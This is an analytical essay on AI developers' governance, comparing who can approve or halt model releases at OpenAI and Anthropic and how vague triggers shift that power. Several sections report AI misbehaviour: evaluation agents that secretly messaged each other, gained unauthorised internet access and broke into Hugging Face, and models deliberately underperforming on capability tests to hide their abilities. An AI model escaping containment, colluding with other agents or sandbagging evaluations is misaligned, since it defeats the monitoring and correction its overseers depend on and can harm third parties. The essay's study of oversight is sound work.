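Neither framework guarantees the committee any time to review a model before release, and the California agreement doesn't either. If OpenAI's leadership accepted a model's remaining risk on Monday and scheduled the release for Wednesday, the committee would have two days to read the reports, find an independent expert and assemble a majority. A guaranteed week with the final reports would make the committee's halting power much more useful, and would add little to the months spent building the model.

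### The overlap between OpenAI's boards

When OpenAI restructured, Kolter was the only director who sat on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's. The California agreement gave OpenAI a year, until late October 2026, to have a second such director. OpenAI met the deadline on 9 September, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher and US government adviser, to its board and to the SSC. He attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

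Nine of the eleven directors, including Altman, sit on both boards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site that calls the appointment "the bare minimum". Any SSC members besides Kolter and Christiano are therefore also directors of the company whose release they would be halting.

The nine could also outvote the two on who sits on the committee. A board can normally change the membership of its own committees, and the California agreement doesn't protect SSC members from removal. OpenAI has to give California advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but replacing a member who resists the board with one who doesn't wouldn't obviously change that authority. Delaware gets advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might include such a replacement.

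Several directors also do business with OpenAI. Before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain counted six of ten directors with commercial ties to the company or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major customer. These ties give directors a reason to want better models sooner, though customers sit on plenty of corporate boards without scandal. The rule that directors must consider only the mission is hard to enforce, because a court can't easily tell what a director was thinking.

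Directors who sit on both the nonprofit and company boards know what the company is doing. A completely separate nonprofit board might be more independent but worse informed. Kolter and Christiano avoid most of this trade-off because they can observe the company's board without owing any duty to its investors. OpenAI could appoint more directors on the same terms.

Critics doubted from the start that the nonprofit would use its powers. One of them, Weissman, called its control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's testimony about delays has since provided some evidence, but he also said that nobody had pushed back, so the delays don't show what would happen if management resisted.

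### When Anthropic's board and trust must approve

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) normally receive a Risk Report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) have approved it. But if marginal risk analysis "plays a major role" in the decision to go ahead, both the board and the LTBT must explicitly approve the report, so either can block it. A report uses this kind of analysis if, for example, it concludes that a model could be seriously dangerous even with its safeguards, but argues for going ahead because two competitors already offer something similar.

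A veto makes sense here because a company relies on this argument when it can't show that its model is safe in absolute terms, and every developer can use the others as an excuse.

Anthropic doesn't specify who judges whether the argument played a major role. Presumably the RSO does, since the RSO interprets the policy. But the RSO is also one of the two officers who would otherwise approve the report without the board or the trust. The officers have a reason to play the argument down, because a report that openly relies on it needs two more approvals. The board and the trust would normally see the report only after the officers had treated it as an ordinary one.

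Anthropic handled a similar question better elsewhere in the same policy. An especially capable model needs an outside review if any one of the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the LTBT judges its Risk Report to be "significantly redacted". Anthropic could use the same rule for marginal risk, and send the report to the board and the LTBT before the officers' decision takes effect.

It would also help to test whether the officers would have gone ahead if no other developer had a comparable model. If not, the comparison played a major role. When Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk, it has to explain in the report how the comparison affected its assessment, so a careful reader could apply this test afterwards.

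OpenAI treats the same argument differently. Its *Preparedness Framework* lets it lower the safeguards it requires if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. It doesn't need special approval from the board. There's no obvious reason why a company couldn't combine OpenAI's limits on what the argument can justify with Anthropic's limits on who can accept it.

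Anthropic's policy gives neither the board nor the trust the power to reverse decisions on ordinary Risk Reports. The board could still tell the chief executive to withdraw a model, under the general authority any company board has over its chief executive. The trust has no such authority, and its main power, apart from its role in outside reviews, is over who sits on the board.

### The trust's directors and the founders' vote

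*The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by Anthropic, describes the company's trust as five people with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some directors, eventually a majority. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. According to *Fortune*'s *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the trust elects a majority of the board, and trustees may not directly hold company stock. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their own company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would not reduce their voting control. That control ends after 90 days with fewer than three of them in the holding company.

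Shareholders don't vote on model releases, so the founders' voting share doesn't let them veto one. It does protect Anthropic from outside investors who might want faster releases, which is good for safety if the founders' judgement is good. But Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is one of the founders, so the directors the trust elects are supervising someone who shares control of most shareholder votes.

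The trust's power has no end date, but it can change. In 2023 Anthropic said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could alter the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. If a rule of that kind still applies and the founders' share counts towards it, the founders can block any change but can't make one alone. They would need about a third of the remaining votes if the threshold is two-thirds of all votes, and about 70% of them if it is 85%.

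### Companies with a parent or a controlling shareholder

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no body comparable to OpenAI's nonprofit or Anthropic's trust above their safety processes. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold roughly half the votes. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and holds a majority of its votes. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which Elon Musk runs and controls.

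A safety team at one of these companies can stop a model only as long as the people above it allow. At Meta, Zuckerberg has the power as a shareholder to replace a board that overrules him on a release. Anthropic's founders also have a voting majority on most questions, but the trust elects most of the directors, so the founders couldn't simply vote out a board that had held up a model.

A parent company can sometimes act as a check. Alphabet's management oversees Google DeepMind's and has a large existing business that a disaster could damage, so it might be more cautious than a laboratory with only one product. But it also wants new models for that business. Unlike OpenAI's directors, Alphabet's have no duty to disregard shareholders' financial interests when they decide about safety.

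### Choosing the decision-makers or vetoing their decisions

There is a good case that the power to appoint and dismiss people matters more than a veto over each release. A veto covers only the decisions that trigger it, and both companies have left those triggers vague. It also offers little protection if the chief executive can dismiss the person who holds it. A chief executive whom the board can dismiss has to consider its views on everything, including matters a release veto wouldn't cover, such as budgets and hiring. The board also doesn't need to understand every test result if it has chosen someone whose judgement it trusts.

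Christiano's appointment to OpenAI's board didn't change the written powers of its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), but it gave the committee a member who seems more likely than most to use them. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at roughly 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He added that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

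The power to dismiss a chief executive is arguably too blunt for controlling ordinary decisions. Suppose replacing the chief executive would harm a company as much as a one-year product delay, while holding back one model for more testing would cause a one-month delay. If the board thought releasing that model would be about as harmful as a three-month delay, it would veto the release if it could, but it wouldn't fire anyone over it. A chief executive who knows this can go ahead with every such release, and the board can only wait until the mistakes add up to enough harm to justify a dismissal.

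Dismissing a chief executive can also fail. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power to remove Altman and did so in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave.

Anthropic's trust is one step further from the release decision than the board. If the trustees objected to a release, they would have to persuade the directors to act or elect new ones, and those directors would then have to confront the chief executive. This could work against a chief executive who had made bad decisions for a year, but it would be far too slow to stop a model due out within days.

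## Which decisions need approval, and who decides that

An approval right applies only when a certain condition, its trigger, is met. The trigger may be that a model is "covered" by the policy, that a use counts as "deployment", or that a danger crosses a threshold. Whoever judges whether the trigger has been met can therefore decide whether the right applies.

Suppose the chief executive of an invented company, Halden, can't release a "significant" new model until the safety committee approves it, but the head of product decides which models are significant. The head of product can avoid the committee's veto by calling the next model an update, and the committee may never learn there was anything to vote on. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has a similar problem as long as nobody outside knows what counts as a "safety and security" matter. Anthropic's board and trust do too,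 because their veto depends on someone judging that marginal risk played a "major role".

### Which models count

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a danger threshold, unless a Safeguards Report already covers the risk. OpenAI gives four examples: frontier models it plans to release, agents that greatly extend what AI can do (including significant ones that only OpenAI staff use), major changes such as publishing a model's weights, and small updates with "unexpectedly significant" gains in ability. Outsiders can easily check only whether a deployment fits the first example.

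The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has the final word in cases of "ambiguity", but the question may never reach it if the team that built a model regards the model as a minor update. The rule on unexpected gains is also slightly circular, because a team discovers such gains by testing, and the framework requires the full set of tests only for models it covers.

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover every model the company has publicly deployed as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, which leaves little room for dispute. They also cover an internal model if Anthropic has "determined" that it could pose risks, from misalignment or from automating research, that significantly exceed those in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any model Anthropic is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

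Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses much greater risks than any it has analysed publicly. If staff begin using a model on 1 May and Anthropic makes that determination on 20 June, the analysis is due by 20 July. A slower assessment would make the deadline later.

### Deployment, testing and training

Internal use can trigger requirements too. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cybersecurity ability. OpenAI doesn't define "large-scale", so it is unclear whether use by fifty engineers would count.

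OpenAI assesses a checkpoint (a saved version of the unfinished model) during training if the company's "forecasts and threat models" justify it. Whoever makes the forecasts therefore strongly influences whether anyone assesses the model before training ends.

The attack on Hugging Face came from an unmonitored OpenAI evaluation, an activity that fitted these categories badly. According to Not For Private Gain, roughly 1,200 agents in the evaluation that were meant to work separately found a way to communicate. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and on frontier training runs that use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which it had considered the riskiest activities. But a model with hacking skills and access to tools can do as much damage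 during a test as during an internal deployment.

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack. For Sol's successor, Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. These are better triggers because an engineer can easily see whether a run involves tools, but someone still has to judge which models are as capable as Sol.

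OpenAI also added a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" of Astra, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). "Blocking" implies that internal use has to wait for the evaluation, which makes the process closer to an approval right than to a test that runs alongside the work. The company doesn't name the person who decides whether a model has passed.

Anthropic doesn't define "relevant," so it is also unclear which training runs need approval from the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon follow. The delay would last until Anthropic can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic judges both its own model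 and its rivals' unreleased work, and it admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether the promise applies.

### The scope of OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses different triggers from the older *Preparedness Framework*, and only the newer document is its official framework under California law.

| | *Preparedness Framework* | *Frontier Governance Framework* |
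|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold | Those that meet definitions in California or EU law |
| Internal use | Significant agents, and large-scale use of models with High cybersecurity ability | "In some cases", for risks from models getting around oversight |
| Development | Must halt at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Risk assessment "may" take place, with no explicit duty to halt |
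| Size of harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Who judges thresholds | The SAG | Nobody named |

Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's newer framework a "watered-down" version of the older one. That is fair for the rules on internal use and on halting development. The newer framework describes its top cybersecurity tier in almost the same words the older one used to define Critical, but reaching that tier doesn't require OpenAI to halt anything.

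In other respects the newer framework is broader. It covers much smaller disasters and adds harmful manipulation and loss of control as risk categories. Its legal definitions also leave OpenAI less room to decide which models count, since they rely partly on how much computing power went into training. That number is much harder for a company to dispute than whether a model is a "substantial" advance. But a dangerous model that needed less computing power could fall outside the definition.

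The phrase "in some cases" restores much of the discretion that the legal definitions remove, because OpenAI doesn't explain which internal uses qualify or who decides. In both documents, OpenAI describes the judgement that a model has reached a threshold as "holistic", but only the older document assigns that judgement to a particular group.

### "Highly capable" and "significantly redacted"

Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report when the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". Very different parties decide whether each condition is met.

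By Anthropic's definition, a model is highly capable "if we conclude" that it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, developers normally gain a factor of 3 from more computing power and another 3 from better methods over a given period, for a combined factor of 9. At double the pace, they would make two periods' progress in one, a factor of 81 (9 × 9).

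In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a steady pace wouldn't cross this threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Suppose AI researchers keep progress at a factor of 9 when it would otherwise have fallen to 3. AI has then doubled the pace (9 is 3 squared), but the threshold hasn't been crossed. This is because Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and a steady trend may simply continue. The choice is defensible, but it shows how much depends on who interprets the definition. "We" presumably means the RSO, who makes judgement calls about the policy.

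By contrast, any one of the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can decide that redaction is significant. Redaction is significant if the missing information would prevent an outside reader from properly assessing Anthropic's conclusions.

If each of the four had a 40% chance of objecting to a bad redaction, and they judged independently, at least one would object 87% of the time (1 − 0.6⁴), compared with 40% for a single judge. The true figure would be lower than 87% because the RSO and chief executive work together and supply much of what the board and the LTBT know. The rule will also produce some unnecessary reviews, but an unnecessary review does far less harm than an unnecessary ban on a release.

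OpenAI's rule on ambiguity and Anthropic's "if we conclude" both concentrate power because a single judgment settles the matter. OpenAI at least names the group that decides, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), though OpenAI's leadership appoints its members. If the SAG decides that the framework doesn't cover a model, nobody else has a stated right to decide that it does, though the board could still step in.

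The redaction rule is also limited, because it requires an outside review only if a model is highly capable and its report is significantly redacted. If Anthropic concludes that the model isn't highly capable, the rule doesn't require a review even if the report is found to be significantly redacted. The LTBT can still request an outside review itself, but the policy gives the board no equivalent right.

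### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, which brought in the framework's requirement for safeguards against misalignment in "large-scale internal deployment". *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by the watchdog group The Midas Project, argued that the rating should have triggered those safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the group also alleged OpenAI had violated the law by skipping them. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied.

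OpenAI had anticipated the problem in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document it published with the model, where it called the framework's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cybersecurity ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

Those three words appear in the framework's column describing risks, but the column listing safeguards doesn't mention autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who co-signed Not For Private Gain's report, said the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him.

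OpenAI's reading fits the rule's purpose. The risk column describes two dangers, people launching more cyberattacks and a model getting around OpenAI's own controls. Safeguards against misalignment mainly address the second, which is a much greater danger if the model can work alone for a long time. But on the wording alone, the critics have the better case. Readers will look for conditions in the list of requirements, which includes one about the scale of deployment but none about autonomy. OpenAI also announced its interpretation on the day it released the model, when the stricter reading would have been inconvenient.

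Even on OpenAI's reading, somebody had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes, such as TerminalBench, which tests command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated this ability and that internal experts, including the SAG, had confirmed this.

OpenAI had used a more cautious standard for cybersecurity than for autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level, but for autonomy it relied on having no evidence that the model had the ability. If OpenAI had also asked whether it could rule out long-range autonomy, it would probably have needed the safeguards even on its own reading. The system card contained some evidence of autonomy, including that US government testers saw the model find new results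 after tens of hours of work on difficult cybersecurity tasks.

OpenAI also couldn't argue that it had met the requirement. It monitored its staff's use of the model only by reviewing actions after they happened, and it conceded that this wasn't adequate protection for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI promised to clarify the rule in future versions of the *Preparedness Framework* but had not published a new version by September. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which appeared in May, doesn't contain the disputed requirement, so a similar complaint under California law would now be harder to make.

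The attack on Hugging Face in July revived the argument. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*).

### Astra and the Critical level

Several experts also told Nolan that the models in the attack appeared to have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

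Johnston thought the models met the definition on a plain reading, but acknowledged that the phrase "of all severity levels" was open to dispute. OpenAI could argue, for example, that the models would have to take control of the core of an operating system to qualify. That objection doesn't affect the alternative test, which has no severity requirement. The models' escape and their theft of test answers from another company look fairly close to a new attack in pursuit of a general goal.

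OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's question about whether the models were Critical. In August, OpenAI confirmed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had rated Sol High. A more capable, unreleased model also took part in the attack. In September, OpenAI described Astra, which did not take part, as the first model it had designated Critical, so it apparently never gave the unreleased model that rating. The framework rates models one at a time and doesn't cover how to rate hundreds of agents that share what they find.

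On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, and on 1 September it announced that Astra had reached that level. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. It had also combined flaws in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary account. In both announcements, OpenAI attributes the judgement to "we" and doesn't name the SAG or anyone else.

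The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but the framework contains no such standard. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the document before any model became Critical, but it did not. Instead, it worked out stronger safeguards during August, while it paused some of the work on Astra. When OpenAI announced in September that Astra was Critical, it also declared the model's safeguards sufficient for release. It released Astra two days later.

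Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising safeguards when it should already have had them. OpenAI could reply that it had only "expected" to update the framework, and that it had learned things from the attack on Hugging Face that it couldn't have written down in 2025. The safeguards seem to have been substantial. In a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their task, Sol tried to do so 56% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did.

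Good safeguards don't solve the problem with the trigger, because OpenAI itself decided when the duty to halt began, what would end it, and whether Astra had met that standard. The "cannot rule out" standard also had weaker consequences for Astra than for GPT-5.3-Codex. In February, uncertainty was enough for OpenAI to treat that model as High. In August, OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, but let work continue as long as the work met stricter security controls. That may have been a reasonable compromise, but the framework called for a "halt".

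### Judgement or fixed scores

A company could avoid many of these arguments by fixing a test score in advance and requiring approval for any model that reaches it. In October 2024, Anthropic moved away from tests chosen in advance, explaining that they could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It has since revised its threshold for automated research twice, in April and July 2026, and acknowledges that the threshold has been difficult to put into practice.

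Scores can also mislead, as OpenAI has found. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from more recent flaws. Scores can also be too low. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about its abilities. OpenAI later found that Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to, which means a model could stay below any fixed score threshold by hiding its abilities.

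Fixed scores can create arbitrary dividing lines too. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2-Codex was not consistent enough at cyberattacks to be rated High. On CVE-Bench, the test OpenAI uses for consistency, that model scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 of the test's challenges, so the gap was about one challenge. OpenAI also considered other evidence, but a strict cut-off between those scores would have separated two very similar results.

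These are good reasons not to clear a model just because it scores below a threshold, but weaker reasons to let the company disregard a high score. A misleadingly high score means the approver spends some time reviewing a harmless model, whereas if staff wrongly explain away a high score, the approver may never review a dangerous one. Relying on judgement also gives the board less control, because directors can approve a test in advance but not the conclusions staff will later reach.

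A company could combine a fixed score with staff judgment. Any model that reached the score would go to the approver automatically, and staff could also refer models that scored lower. Only the approver could excuse a model that had reached the score. OpenAI came close to this with GPT-5.3-Codex, which passed all three of its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI treated the model as High even though it regarded those tests as insufficient proof. The critics accepted that rating but objected to the finding on long-range autonomy, for which OpenAI had no threshold.

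OpenAI already applies a similar rule to urgent alerts. When its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

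## Who had the final say in recorded decisions

More is publicly known about OpenAI's decisions than about other developers', mainly because of a lawsuit and an accident. In May 2026, a jury heard Elon Musk's case that OpenAI, which he co-founded, had abandoned its charitable mission, and several witnesses testified about how the company had released its models. Two months later, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and the company published a timeline of what its staff did before and after the attack.

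### The joint safety board with Microsoft

Before OpenAI published a safety framework, it shared a Deployment Safety Board (DSB) with Microsoft, its biggest investor. The DSB reviewed new models for serious risks before their public release. People who dealt with the board say its approval was required, which would mean it held an approval right.

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the *New York Times* in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then withdrew the denial and acknowledged that the DSB hadn't reviewed the test beforehand. According to Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), OpenAI's independent directors learned of the test only because an employee stopped one of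 them in a hallway after a board meeting.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, discussed the DSB at the trial. *TechCrunch*'s *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reported that she didn't think the model itself was a huge risk, but wanted OpenAI to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness, but she also conceded that she thought OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI. Microsoft's admission is even stronger evidence, because the company had nothing to gain from making it.

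Microsoft decided to run the test, and the DSB could do little to stop it because Microsoft already had the model. According to Kokotajlo, the DSB also did nothing to prevent a wider rollout once it found out. If a partner needs approval to release a model, the safest arrangement is to withhold the model or its access keys until the partner has that approval.

Hagey describes two further episodes. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the DSB had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the paperwork and found that the DSB had approved only one. In 2023, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, didn't need to go through the DSB. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, Jason Kwon, who said he was confused about where Altman had got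 that impression.

The evidence about GPT-4 Turbo is weaker than the evidence about India. It comes from messages that reached the directors while they were considering whether to dismiss Altman, and he may have misunderstood his lawyers. But the episode shows how a review board can lose its veto without being overruled. If Murati had accepted Altman's account, the DSB might never have known there was a model to review. Letting the DSB decide which models it had to review would have prevented this.

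OpenAI's directors had even less say over ChatGPT, which the company released in November 2022. Field and Lopatto (2026), covering the trial live for *The Verge*, reported testimony from Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, that nobody had notified the board in advance. She said the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about it. Zilis has children with Musk, so she was hardly a neutral witness, but Toner gave a similar account on a podcast in 2024. The board's power to dismiss the chief executive, which it used a year later, did not ensure that it was told about the release beforehand.

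### Kolter's testimony about delays

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), gave the clearest evidence that a body outside management has held up a release. In testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models" and that its requests for information had delayed models "many other times as well".

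Kolter's quoted testimony doesn't date the delays, so it's unclear which rule the committee was acting under. Since October 2025, OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware have let the committee halt a release. If it asked for the delays before then, it had to rely on an unpublished board resolution. The word "requested" is also odd if the committee could order a delay. Because nobody at OpenAI pushed back, Kolter's account is consistent with either a committee that had a veto or one that gave advice management happened to accept.

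The informal delays may be better evidence of real power. If a release waits until the committee has its data, the committee can delay it without voting against it. OpenAI denies its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) this power by saying the group can't "filibuster". The release waited for the SSC, even if management held it only out of courtesy or because going ahead would have looked terrible.

Kolter testified under oath, and OpenAI's staff could easily have contradicted a false account. But OpenAI was defending itself against a claim that it had abandoned its mission, so evidence of an active safety committee helped its case. Lopatto and Field (2026) also reported his testimony about formal delays, which confirms what he said but not whether it was true.

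The public still doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, what it asked for or whether OpenAI provided it. A two-day wait for a missing test result and a three-month wait for a better safeguard would both match Kolter's description. The delays might not have postponed any release if the models weren't ready anyway. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI in September 2026 to disclose when and how the committee had used its authority. OpenAI could do this without revealing anything sensitive by publishing the number of delays each year, their length and the general reason for each.

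Kolter also said that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, in teams such as safeguards, preparedness and alignment. They could answer almost any question the committee thought to ask, but they all work for the company whose releases the committee reviews.

### The decisions before and after the Hugging Face attack

On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research systems. Staff traced the activity to an evaluation of OpenAI models' hacking skills. The on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required", according to the technical report OpenAI published in August, and the run continued.

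Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the same event as a decision by the on-call staff. If the staff only gave advice, somebody else was responsible for the decision, and OpenAI's account of that day doesn't identify who. In practice, the advice probably determined the outcome, because the evaluation was already running and nobody had to act for it to continue once the staff had said it didn't need to stop.

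The agents' activity disabled an internal service on 4 July, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. It took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses it knew about. OpenAI resumed the cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The agents regained internet access on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

Whoever allowed the restart probably didn't know enough to make a good decision. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team had seen signs in late May that agents were leaving messages for each other and getting unauthorised internet access. The leaders responsible for the July response didn't know about the messages or understand their significance, so they treated the problem mainly as a security flaw to patch, although the models' behaviour was also a reason to keep the evaluations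 off.

OpenAI detected more suspicious activity on 19 July and began to stop the evaluations. On 20 July it connected the activity to a breach that Hugging Face had announced four days earlier, and informed Hugging Face. It told the public quickly, on 21 July, but it had little choice by then because Hugging Face had already made the attack public, reported it to law enforcement and begun investigating.

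#### Whether anyone had to approve them

OpenAI's published frameworks didn't require anyone's approval for any of these decisions. The *Preparedness Framework* sets conditions for deploying a model and for developing one at the Critical level, but the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and had not rated Critical. The newer *Frontier Governance Framework* covers some internal models that might get around oversight, a description that fits this incident fairly well. But it doesn't require a particular person's agreement before staff start or restart a test.

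The best argument that someone outside the team should have had a say rests on the SSC's right to approve "safety and security" actions. Restarting a hacking test two days after staff discovered a serious compromise of an internal service sounds like one. But the committee could have used that right only if someone had recognised the restart as a safety and security action and told the committee.

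No one could reasonably expect a committee of part-time directors to review every alert. OpenAI's on-call staff presumably handle many, and stopping an expensive evaluation each time would make testing very slow. OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and the 27 June advice does look worse now than it may have looked that day.

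The restart on 7 July is harder to excuse. The evaluations had already stopped, so waiting another day for a second opinion would have disrupted the work much less than interrupting a run. OpenAI could have required a named person outside the evaluation team to approve any restart after a security incident, and to first ask other teams whether they had seen anything related. Someone might then have mentioned what the team had noticed in May.

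#### What the safety committee knew

OpenAI hasn't said whether the SSC knew about the earlier escapes. When it announced the incident on 21 July, after the attack, OpenAI (2026) said the committee was overseeing its investigation and getting regular briefings on the new security controls.

The committee seems unlikely to have known about the agents' messages in early July, since the leaders handling the incident didn't. But someone could have told the committee about the outage or the 27 June alert, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to clarify this.

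The SAG also appears late in the record. On 28 July OpenAI said it would review the incident with the SAG and the SSC once its investigation was complete. The public account of June and early July doesn't mention the SAG, although the group is supposed to decide whether a model has reached a danger threshold. It may have been involved without OpenAI saying so.

#### How good the evidence is

The report is fairly strong evidence about the dates and what OpenAI's staff decided, since much of it embarrasses the company. OpenAI also had CrowdStrike, a security company, validate the key findings. But the report mainly covers technical lessons, and OpenAI said it was still separately reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training or testing.

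The independent evidence doesn't fill that gap. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the advice of 27 June, the response of 5 and 6 July or the detection on 19 July. To learn why people kept the evaluation running, an outside investigator would have needed to examine events from May onwards.

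### OpenAI's pauses

After the attack, OpenAI stopped several kinds of work. There were at least five separate stops between July and October, although news reports often referred to a single two-week pause.

| What OpenAI stopped | When it stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research jobs in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that might reach the internet | Immediately after the Hugging Face incident | Job by job, as OpenAI judged each one safe |
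| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | After the incident, for two weeks | At a smaller scale first |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold when OpenAI announced the pauses on 18 August | 28 August |
| Work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules | 7 August | As each job met the new rules |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September | 1 October |

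The *Preparedness Framework* explains only some of OpenAI's decisions to slow or stop work. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development because the model might have reached the Critical level. No similar finding prompted the stops immediately after the incident, which OpenAI's management seems to have ordered because it was worried. OpenAI said the work to secure its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

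The decision to stop is some evidence that executives do not always choose speed. But they stopped after an attack on another company that had already made the news. A warning known only to their own staff is a harder test, and OpenAI did not stop in response to such warnings on 27 June and 7 July.

In its announcements of 18 August and 1 September, OpenAI says that "we" paused or restarted the work, without naming who gave the order. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained the new monitoring to reporters, but that doesn't show that the decision was his. A reasonable guess is that the chief executive approved the largest stops, since they affected the whole company's plans. That guess is less convincing for individual research jobs.

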